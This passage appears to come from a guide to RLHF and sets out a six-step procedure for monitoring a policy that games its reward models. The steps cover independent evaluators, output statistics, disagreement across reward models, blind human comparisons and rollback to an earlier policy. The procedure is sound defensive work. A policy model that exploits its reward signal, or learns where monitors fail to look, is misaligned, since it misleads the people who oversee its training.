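
### A monitoring procedure

A guarantee is out of reach for most developers, but the cheaper checks can be combined:

1. Before training, choose an evaluator with a different pretrained model from the scorers' and no exposure to their preference data. Test it on close pairs of answers to the same prompt, using human ratings or checkable answers. Keep a second evaluator unused until the end.
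2. Record length, list use, copying and word frequencies for the starting policy and for the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data.
3. At regular intervals during training, have the policy answer the same held-out prompts, including some problems with checkable answers. Plot the reward alongside the evaluator's win rate, the accuracy, the output statistics and the disagreement, after subtracting each member's average for the prompt.
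4. Pause and read the highest-scoring responses if the reward rises while the win rate or accuracy falls, if a statistic moves well outside the preference data, or if disagreement climbs.
5. Even without a warning, ask people to compare a few hundred random answers with an earlier policy's answers to the same prompts, without telling them which is which. Add a separate sample of responses with high reward and low disagreement, where shared errors are most likely to be hiding.
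6. If the raters don't prefer the new answers, return to the last policy whose answers they did prefer. Collect comparisons that cover the exploit, retrain the reward models on them, and use different comparisons for the next check.
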